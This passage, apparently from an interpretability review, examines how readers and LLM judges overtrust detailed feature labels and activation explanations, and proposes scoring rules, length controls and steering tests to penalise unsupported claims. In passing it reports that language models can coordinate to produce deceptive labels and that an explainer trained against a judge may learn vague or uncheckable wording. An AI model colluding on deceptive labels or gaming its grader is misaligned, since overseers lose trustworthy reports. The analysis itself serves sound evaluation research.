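| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reading a one-sided argument slightly improved people's judgements, raising acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of incorrect ones by about 5. Misplaced trust was most common in the group that read no explanation, where 47% of the accepted answers were wrong. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, but these results support a milder conclusion. Each group made only about 100 judgements of incorrect answers, so a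 difference of 5 points could easily be chance.

The group that read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest incorrect answers. A label or an activation explanation nearly always gives one reading of the evidence and leaves out the case against it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that where extra training and prompting made language models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. The study had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting raised it by up to 27%, largely by getting models to bring in more information at the right moment. Nobody trains explainers to persuade, but a prompt that requires specifics also pushes a model to supply facts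 whether or not it has good ones.

Participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) rated a chatbot's answers as more trustworthy when they came with citations, which at least give readers a way to check the answer. Alleged quotations in an activation explanation look like the same kind of support, but a reader who checks them against the source text will find that most are invented.

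### Why detail appeals

Adding detail to a claim can make it seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who is single, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

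Some of these students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still chose the conjunction. People make the error less often when asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers.

Another of their experiments is closer to what happens when someone reads a label. At a forecasting conference in 1982, one group of professionals estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%. Each group saw only one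 version, just as a reader usually sees only one label for a feature, so the second group couldn't compare theirs with the shorter one and see that the added detail made the scenario less likely.

A label may benefit in the same way when its details make a coherent story, as in the label about Korean grammatical particles. But the two situations differ, because a reader choosing between two labels may want the more useful one, and a narrower label is more useful if it is true.

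Irrelevant technical detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made explanations, particularly bad ones, more satisfying to 81 people without training in neuroscience. Students on a neuroscience course responded in much the same way, but 48 experts did not find explanations more satisfying with the remark.

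The remarks also made the explanations longer, which might have accounted for their appeal. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) tested this in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* and found that people preferred longer explanations and, independently of length, explanations with neuroscience. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested a related claim, that pictures of brains make scientific articles more convincing, in ten experiments with almost 2,000 people and found little or no effect.

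The nearest equivalent in an activation explanation would be a clause about the model's internal processing, such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news". Readers may find the whole explanation more satisfying because that clause sounds like a mechanism. Expertise may protect interpretability researchers less than it protected the neuroscientists. The neuroscientists could tell from their own knowledge that the brain facts were irrelevant, but nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a clause about a particular activation is true.

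Fluency doesn't show that an explanation is accurate either. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The same researchers later compared the language of these explanations with that of genuine ones and found few systematic differences. The researchers could identify the false explanations only because they had an independent record of each choice.

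### The missing experiment on labels

No published experiment seems to have varied the length or confidence of interpretability labels and measured how much readers trusted them. The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions. The annotators who tested *SAEExplainer* did better with some labels than with others, but that test measured how useful the labels were, not how much people trusted them. A DECODE researcher changed verdicts on three features, which suggests that labels can influence how people read the evidence, but this was only one person.

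The effect may be smaller for short labels. Steyvers and colleagues used long explanations that were 40 to 81 words longer than the short ones, while two labels for a feature may differ by only 20 words. Labels also give no arguments, and a reader who doubts one can usually check it against the activating texts. Activation explanations are more like the explanations in the study, because they are longer than labels and harder to check.

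Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether readers overtrust detailed labels. They could give reviewers labels that make the same claims in 10 words and in 40, along with versions that contain one false detail, and ask how likely each label is to be correct. Until somebody does, the idea is plausible but rests on analogy.

### How researchers learned to control for length

Models read far more labels than people do, so their preferences matter too. The best-known attempt to correct a model judge for length is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

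This score was easy to inflate. Dubois and colleagues gave the baseline model itself an extra instruction to be either concise or as detailed as possible:

| Instruction | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction in the last column comes from a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

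$$P = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

P is the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b. The θ terms are the general quality of each model. The middle term is the effect of length, where ℓ is the length of an answer, σ is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 500 to 600 extra words barely changes the length term. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each model.

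After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with human votes on a public leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98.

The correction reduced the penalty for being concise to eight points. Those points may reflect bias that the regression didn't remove, or they may be fair, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

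A developer could game the method by cutting short a model's bad answers, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and discount them. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length term φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The method also needs both short and long answers from each model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model always writes at length, the regression can only extrapolate how its short answers would fare.

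Controlling for length poses a more basic problem for labels, because added length can make a label more accurate. "'Stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is longer than "stop" because it includes a condition that the feature needs. If longer labels are often better for this reason, a length control will remove part of their merit as if it were bias. It also can't distinguish a true condition from an invented one of the same length.

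### Current judges and padding

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that length bias has almost disappeared. They tested 21 judges on pairs of real chatbot answers and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was about 0.01 or less for every judge. But Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found a strong preference for long answers in some of the same models:

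| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The two studies measured different things. In real pairs, the longer answer may be better or worse for reasons unrelated to its length, which can hide a bias. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so an unbiased judge should have declared a tie. A score of +0.44 means that Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Soumik's is the better test of length bias, but 50 pairs is a small sample, and Claude's apparent preference for brevity rests on six pairs.

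Soumik also tested whether judges recognise when length is useful. When one answer was complete and the other was cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Formatting mattered more than length. Four of the five judges preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with net preferences of +0.40 to +0.76. Two human annotators chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. This preference for formatting could bias any comparison between an ordinary label and an activation explanation from Claude, because Claude's explanations come in short paragraphs with bold headings.

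These judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer judges in October 2026. They used 500 pairs of correct answers, with one answer in each pair clearer than the other. A model told to add no new information then padded one answer in each pair with redundant sentences. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each judge chose the padded answer.

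| Judge | Clearer answer padded | Less clear answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose padded answers more often, but all five judges from 2026 chose them less often. The changes in the last column are small because the newer judges rarely chose the less clear answer to begin with.

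Lukassen and colleagues count this preference for shorter answers as a bias because the prompt told the judges to ignore length. The preference is arguably reasonable, since the judges had to choose the better answer and redundant sentences make an answer less clear. For anyone grading labels, it is also less of a problem than the older bias toward longer answers.

Invented citations had an even larger effect. Adding one to the better answer made the 2026 judges choose it 32 to 39 points less often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it slightly more often. Some of the citations were implausible, so judges might respond better to real ones.

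The padding results don't show that current judges can detect overclaiming, because the padding only added words, while an unsupported detail may be a single word. Lukassen and colleagues also tested false content, and the 2026 judges overlooked broken reasoning in only 2% to 10% of cases beyond chance. But that reasoning was deliberately absurd, as in one example where the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. A judge that catches this might still accept a more plausible error, such as the wrong Korean king.

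Researchers with millions of labels to grade may also choose weaker judges to save money. Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Most of these models responded to padding less strongly, and one, Clef Flash, chose padded answers more often.

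Any bias a judge has toward longer, more confident explanations matters little in detection and fuzzing, where the scorer only has to apply the label. It matters more when a model picks the best of several labels or rates how informative an explanation is. A judge that also receives the activating texts can check the explanation's details against them. Without those texts, it has only the explanation to go by, much like the people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

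### How a caution gets lost

Readers also form their opinion of a method from how others describe it, as with the public presentation of natural language autoencoders. In their paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are careful about how far readers should trust the explanations.

Anthropic announced the method in May 2026 under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The post compares activations to neural activity and states that they encode Claude's thoughts. It contrasts earlier tools, whose output needs trained interpreters, with this method, which it says "does speak for itself". One figure caption states that an explanation "reveals" Claude's suspicions, although the main text uses more careful words such as "suggest" and "indicative".

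The post also discloses the method's weaknesses fairly prominently. It says the most important limitation is that explanations can be wrong, gives an invented quotation as an example, and warns that claims about the model's reasoning can be wrong too. It describes the hidden-motive test as a toy model and says its results should be treated with caution.

The post doesn't report how often explanations are wrong. It says only that they "sometimes" make false claims about the text, while in the paper's own test, roughly three-quarters of the specific claims were unsupported. "Sometimes" is accurate, but a reader of the post would probably guess a much lower rate. The post does give rates of test awareness, but it omits the paper's advice to use them only for comparisons.

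Press coverage was even less careful. According to Šekrst and Geld, the news site GIGAZINE described the method as converting the thoughts of AI models into language, and 36Kr described it as revealing the actual thoughts of large models. Šekrst and Geld trace this wording to the announcement, since it doesn't appear in the paper. They worry that a regulator who has read such coverage might treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence.

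Two headlines don't show what readers believed, and Šekrst and Geld are slightly too harsh on the announcement, since they quote its cautions themselves. But the placement of those cautions probably didn't help. Anthropic put its main cautions about accuracy near the end of the announcement, after the rabbit, the blackmail test and the hidden motive, whereas in the medical experiment the words of doubt came at the start of the answers they applied to.

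## How should a reviewer penalise unwarranted specificity?

A reviewer should mark a label down for each false claim and give almost no credit for claims too vague to be wrong. Penalising length does neither. It is hard to decide how large the penalty for a false claim should be. If it is too small, an explainer can gain by guessing at details, and if it is large, an explainer can do well by writing nothing specific.

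### What a length penalty does

The simplest rule takes a fixed amount off a label's score for every word:

$$S = A - \lambda w$$

Here A is the label's score on some test, w is the number of words, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the "stop" example, the label "stop" has an F1 of 0.33 over the whole corpus. The label "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is four words longer and has an F1 of 1.00, so the wrong label, "stop", would win only if the penalty were more than 0.17 points per word. But on a test with the five strongest excerpts and five random ones, both labels nearly always score 1, so even a tiny penalty would put "stop" ahead. The penalty therefore matters most when the test is too weak to show whether the extra words are needed.

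A length penalty also deducts almost nothing from short labels that are wrong. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne faulted both the two-word label "short substrings" and an 89-word list of days and time ranges. The list would lose more than 40 times as many points as the two-word label, even though the list was technically correct and the two-word label was wrong.

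Schulz and Fallows (2025), in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, search for the shortest possible label, a single token. A language model uses each candidate to predict when the feature fires, and the search balances accurate predictions against natural wording. In proof-of-concept experiments, the method found readable labels in several domains. One token is enough to describe a feature that fires on "forever", but it can't specify that a feature fires on "stop" only after certain words.

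When two labels make the same claims, a reviewer can fairly choose the shorter one without running an experiment. For example, "story" is better than "tokens related to the word 'story'".

### When a claim is worth making

Suppose that a true claim earns v points, a false one costs c, and silence earns nothing. If a claim has probability p of being true, making it is worth, on average,

$$pv - (1-p)c$$

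This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{v+c}$$

This table illustrates the rule with accuracy rates that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured for explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The points are invented.

| Kind of claim | Chance of being true | Average points if v = 1, c = 1 | If v = 4, c = 1 | If v = 4, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 0.64 | +0.28 | +2.20 | +1.12 |
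| Entity | 0.28 | −0.44 | +0.40 | −1.76 |
| Detail | 0.24 | −0.52 | +0.20 | −2.08 |

When true and false claims count equally, a claim is worth including only if its probability of being true exceeds 0.5, and only themes meet that threshold. If a reviewer gives four points for each true detail but takes off only one for each false one, the threshold for details falls to 0.2, and an explainer gains by including details that are wrong three times out of four. A typical detail is true 24% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.26 points (4 × 0.24 / 0.76) before including one lowered the expected score. A bonus for detail without a matching penalty therefore rewards overclaiming. Prompts that demand specifics and forbid hedging probably have a similar effect.

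The rule applies to each claim's own chance of being true, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose that a fifth of details are 80% likely to be true and the rest are 10% likely. The average is only 24%, but an explainer that can tell the two groups apart should keep the first and drop the second. A reviewer who banned all details would also lose the ones that are likely to be true. Checking whether a claim recurs in explanations of neighbouring tokens helps to separate the two groups.

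The right values of v and c depend on what readers do with the label. Somebody searching Neuronpedia for features about Korean loses little if one result also responds to Japanese. An auditor could lose much more if a false detail leads them to conclude that a model was unaware of a test, so c should be higher for audits.

Claims that are true but empty need separate treatment, because they never incur the penalty. A small charge k for every claim deals with them. A claim must then satisfy

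$$p > \frac{c+k}{v+c}$$

and a claim that tells the reader nothing (v close to 0) loses points even if it is certain to be true. With v = c = 1 and k = 0.1, the threshold for ordinary claims rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. This is a better use for a length penalty than making it the main rule.

An explainer can use hedges to avoid penalties if the judge gives full credit for "often in formal writing" when the feature fires in formal writing but deducts nothing when it doesn't. One remedy is to require the explainer to give a probability, q, with each claim, and to set the penalty at (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. The expected penalty is lowest when q equals the actual probability that the claim is true, so overstating and understating confidence both increase it.

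### Training explanations to be accurate

Bazzani and Mossing came closest to testing such a rule when they added a reward for accuracy while training natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the source text up to the activation, four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and a shuffled group of explanations of that activation. It scored each explanation from 1 to 9, where 9 meant every claim was specific and correct, 5 meant mostly correct with a small error or some minor filler, and 1 meant mostly invented, wrong or impossible to check.

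This rubric deducts many points for errors such as misquotes and wrong names, and gives almost no credit for vague truths like "this is a text about a topic". The judge checks claims about what comes next against the continuations, which is fairer than simply comparing them with the source text. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, the claim about a rabbit would earn credit because the model's next line ends with "rabbit", while the invented white jacket would lose points.

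If s is the judge's score, the explanation's reward changes by

$$\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4}$$

Bazzani and Mossing set β to 0.0213, which made this term responsible for about half of the variation in the total reward.

A first attempt to penalise false claims throughout training reduced their number, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer and more hedged rather than more informative. For example, one source text announces a Korean language event whose winner will receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary explanation wrongly names UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The explanation produced with the penalty names no university and describes an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", likely in a university setting.

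The threshold rule predicts this outcome. If an activation doesn't contain the university's name, the verbalizer can only guess, and a wrong guess is penalised more than leaving the name out. Training also compares each explanation only with others of the same activation, so a vague one can score higher because the others contain errors. Dropping the names was probably correct, but the explanation is still long, with phrases such as "institutional recognition element" where the names used to be. A small penalty for empty claims might have removed some of this padding.

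Bazzani and Mossing then applied the accuracy reward only in 50 extra iterations after the usual 500. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims, and Opus 4.8's ratings of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Stopping early limits the vagueness, but the same reward would presumably still favour it if training continued.

There are two reasons for caution about the improvement. Opus 4.8 both supplied the reward and graded the results, so the verbalizer may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The accuracy measure also leaves out claims the judge can't check, so an explanation could score better by replacing doubtful statements about the text with unverifiable ones about the model's thinking. The rubric gives unverifiable claims no credit, but that doesn't make them more accurate, and they are often the claims auditors care about most.

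The late reward also made explanations less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the model's activations. Lek and colleagues had warned that supervision from the source text would bias explanations away from information that only the activations contain. The injected concept isn't in the text, so the drop is consistent with their warning. A penalty based on the source text can therefore make an explanation more accurate about the text but less useful as a description of the activation.

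A simpler reward, proposed in July 2026, needs no judge. Software extracts the names, numbers and similar items from an explanation and rewards the share that occur in the source text. This takes little compute, and it doesn't favour vague wording in the same way, because general statements about topic and style aren't scored. But an explanation with one correct name scores 1, while one with five correct names and one wrong one scores 0.83, so the reward still favours naming very little. It also can't detect a false statement about a real name, such as a claim that Cornell is in Korea. And it would count the rabbit as an error, because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

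### Reviewing one label claim by claim

A reviewer of finished labels has time to test individual claims, which is an advantage over a training reward. The label from Paulo and colleagues about "directional movement or change" is a useful case because the evidence supports some of its claims better than others.

A reviewer starts by splitting the label into claims and matching each to evidence. Lek and colleagues require their judge to quote the source text whenever it marks a claim as supported or contradicted, so that others can check the verdict. The same requirement works for labels. A reviewer who can't quote an excerpt for a claim should treat the claim as untested, however plausible it sounds.

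| Claim in the label | A test that could defeat it | Decision on the published excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| The words are prepositions or verbs | Compare "she returned the book" with "the return of the book" | Cut, because "a return of responsibility" contradicts it |
| They denote directional movement or change | Try "marched forward" and "turned left" | Narrow to "going back" if neither activates the feature |
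| They often signal a return or reversal | Try "retreat", "regression" and "go back" | Keep as the main claim |
| The shift may be of position, state or context | Try "the mood changed" and "they moved on to another topic" | Cut, or mark as untested |

"Going back" is a narrower claim than "directional movement", so it needs support too. The five excerpts that suggested this wording can't also confirm it, so the proper test is whether the feature fires on texts about other kinds of movement. If it fires on "marched forward", the original wording, "directional movement", was right on this point.

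Such texts are hard negatives if the feature doesn't fire on them. A human reviewer could find more by doing what Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent does, which is to write pairs of texts that differ only in the element under test, and edge cases designed to prove the current label wrong.

The reviewer should also test the label on weaker activations, and may not have to go far down the list to find excerpts that don't fit. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* describes a feature whose label refers to the word "Redbubble" and to function words in instructional text about that print-on-demand platform. The explainer had read the five strongest excerpts. The top three are about earning money on Redbubble, but the fourth looks like the FAQ page of a honey shop. The seventh is a release note about a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about an Indian forest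 bandit.

That label was an overclaim even on the explainer's own sample. The same experiment covered 40 features from a dictionary of 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B. The explainer wrote each label from the feature's five strongest excerpts, and the label was then tested on the next ten. Average detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance. Some of these features may have no describable pattern, as Meng and colleagues found for most features they inspected in a dictionary of the same size for the same model. The right label for such a feature is "no pattern found".

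Once the test includes weaker activations and hard negatives, the reviewer can delete each claim in turn and score the label again on the same texts. If the score falls, the claim is worth keeping. If the score doesn't change, the reviewer should cut the claim or mark it as untested. If the score rises, the claim may be wrong, or the scorer may have misapplied it, so someone should check the texts by hand.

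Repeating both detection and fuzzing helps. Paulo and colleagues describe a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, so the scorer could recognise the right words but not the right texts. Deleting the clause about tone and repeating the detection test would show whether that clause caused the low score.

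After cutting unwarranted details from a label, the reviewer should check that it still separates the feature from similar ones, for instance with discrimination scoring. Otherwise the process could reduce every label to something safe but useless, such as "verbs".

What remains of the label should come with a short record of its evidence: the layer, the corpus, and the range of activation strengths the reviewer tested. Neuronpedia already stores much of this. Its page for one GPT-2 Small feature, labelled "phrases related to directional movement", gives the layer (4), the corpus (OpenWebText) and the sample size (24,576 prompts of 128 tokens). The feature fires on 0.406% of tokens, or about 12,800 times in the sample. But the page doesn't show any activating texts or which activations the explainer read, so a visitor can't tell how many of those firings the label fits.

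For the feature in Paulo and colleagues' illustration, a revised entry might read: "Words about going back, such as 'return' and 'retreat'. Based on five excerpts; weaker activations and effects on output not tested." This is about as long as the original label, but it is better because readers can judge from the second sentence how far to trust the claim.

### Claims about what a feature does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes features by their effect on the model's output, since activating texts can't support claims about effects. A reviewer can apply the same distinction to a label's wording. "Fires on" needs evidence from activating texts and hard negatives. "Promotes" needs at least the list of tokens that the feature makes more likely, and "makes the model" needs an experiment in which researchers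 change the feature and observe what happens.

One such experiment may not be enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements in which the model points out that it is an AI. They steered the model by adding the feature's direction, ŵ, to its activations at strength c:

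$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + c\,\hat{w}$$

Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. When the feature was strengthened to c = 500, the model began to replace the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at c = 1,000 the disclaimers were gone. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, their rate should have stayed high. This example is weak evidence on its own, because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B produced a cleaner switch from disclaimers to a collective "we".

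Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes how the feature behaves only in one range of strengths. It is unclear how common this is. They found no further coherent switches when they screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen, but much of the output had already broken down at the strengths that changed its style.

Steering one feature at a time can also hide an effect. Three features in Qwen could each be suppressed without harming unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three turned some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre into sentences full of placeholder text. Adding random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount tested whether the size of the disturbance alone explained this. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. A label calling any one of these features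 unnecessary for these tasks would have been true of that feature alone but misleading about the group.

A label that makes a causal claim needs steering tests at several strengths and in both directions, with random vectors of equal size for comparison. The reviewer also has to read the outputs, because common automatic checks for loops and unusual lengths missed some cases where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A model that repeats a few phrases about returning might seem to confirm a label about going back, even though the steering has only damaged its writing.

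### Cost and weak points

At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring one label costs about 0.6 cents by detection and 0.7 cents by fuzzing. A label with four claims needs five versions, the original and one with each claim deleted, and scoring them all by both methods costs about 6 cents. A million features would cost $63,000. The 50 features that matter in one attribution graph would cost about $3, plus the cost of finding hard negatives. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost $20 to $85 for the same 50.

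Labels are therefore worth reviewing when someone is about to rely on them. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* notes that Anthropic's published work on attribution graphs includes no label scores, so readers would learn something new from even a basic review.

Deletion tests are the least reliable part of the procedure. With 200 test texts, deleting a clause may change the scorer's answer on only a few. If the clause didn't help or hurt accuracy overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to be better or worse. Five changes in the same direction would then happen by chance about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. A clause that affects fewer than six texts therefore can't meet the usual 5% significance threshold, even if deleting it makes every changed answer worse. The reviewer needs more texts of the kind the clause describes.

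The choice of score also matters. EleutherAI found that simulation scoring is biased toward recall, so deleting "after 'don't' or 'won't'" might hardly lower that score, and a reviewer who trusted it would remove a true and necessary condition. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.59 with detection scores and only 0.32 with embedding scores. Embedding takes the least compute of the three, but it is a poor choice for deciding which clauses to cut.

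Overlapping claims cause another problem. If a label mentions both "returning" and "going back", deleting either phrase alone changes nothing, so a careless reviewer could cut both. It is safer to remove the least useful claim first and then retest what is left.

For activation explanations, the equivalent test is to delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. This test is much weaker, because good reconstruction doesn't require true claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) showed this in an experiment with a false warm start. A reviewer should check claims against the source text and the model's continuation, and use reconstruction only as a hint.

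Judges can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues describe the usual process as a loop in which language models both write and grade the explanations, and they cite a finding that models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. Agreement among the three explainers in their own system is useful, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the explainers may share a bias. If all three miss a spelling pattern because they look for meaning first, their agreement makes the wrong label look more reliable.

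Using a different model as judge and hiding who wrote each label should both reduce this risk. In the human test in *SAEExplainer*, annotators didn't know which method had produced a label or which feature it belonged to. They also had to use the label instead of rating it, so an impressive style was less likely to affect the result.

### Counting bits instead of words

Description length offers a more principled way to penalise long labels. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to transmit it, and prefers the shorter of two explanations if all else is equal. All else is rarely equal for labels, so the fit to the data has to count too. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the idea to a different problem, gives the standard form:

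$$|G| + |D:G|$$

|G| is the length of the hypothesis, and |D:G| is the number of bits needed to record the data once the hypothesis is known. Minimising only |G| favours hypotheses that are too general, and minimising only |D:G| favours ones that are too specific. For a label, |G| is the cost of its words, and |D:G| is the cost of listing where the feature really fires, given what the label predicts.

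The "stop" corpus has a million excerpts, and the feature fires in 200 of them. Suppose that each word of a label costs 12 bits, enough to pick one word from a list of 4,096. The costs are then roughly as follows:

| Label | Bits for the label | Bits to correct its predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0 | 2,741 | 2,741 |
| "stop" | 12 | 717 | 729 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 36 | 782 | 818 |
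| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The same, plus "in pleas to a person who is about to give up" | 192 | 0 | 192 |

The correct label easily beats "stop" despite being five times as long, because its four extra words remove 717 bits of corrections. The clause about pleas adds 132 bits and removes none, so it is left out, even if every activating text happens to be such a plea. A short false label such as "go" would add few bits but leave almost all of the 2,741 bits still needed. This method therefore avoids both faults of a plain length penalty and excludes unsupported detail.

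Scoring labels by description length can also leave out true conditions when there is little data. Adding "after 'don't' or 'won't'" to the label "stop" makes it 48 bits longer. If a reviewer has a set of texts that all contain "stop", and the feature fires on half of them, the condition saves about one bit per text, so it reduces the total length only after about 50 texts. With ten texts, "stop" alone would score better, even though it gets half of them wrong and the longer label gets them all right.

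The penalty per word is also arbitrary, and changing it would move the break-even point. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that researchers ultimately want short descriptions of a network's computation, while existing methods shorten descriptions of its activations or parameters, which are only proxies. The number of English words in a label is an even less direct proxy, because a feature might be simple for the network but hard to put into words, or the reverse.

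Paulo and colleagues tested a practical relative of this idea, called surprisal scoring. It measures how much a label z helps a language model predict a text x, compared with an uninformative label z̃:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z̃)$$

A good label should help more with activating texts than with others. Scores based on this idea had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings, about half that of fuzzing, though Paulo and colleagues think their setup could be improved. Until someone finds a better way to count the bits, description length is more useful for checking a reviewer's reasoning than for scoring labels.

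The method also gives no credit for causal claims as long as the data consist only of firings. "Makes the model write about returning" adds words and corrects no predictions, so the method would always delete it, even if it is true. The method could credit such a claim only if a reviewer added the outputs of steering experiments to the data.
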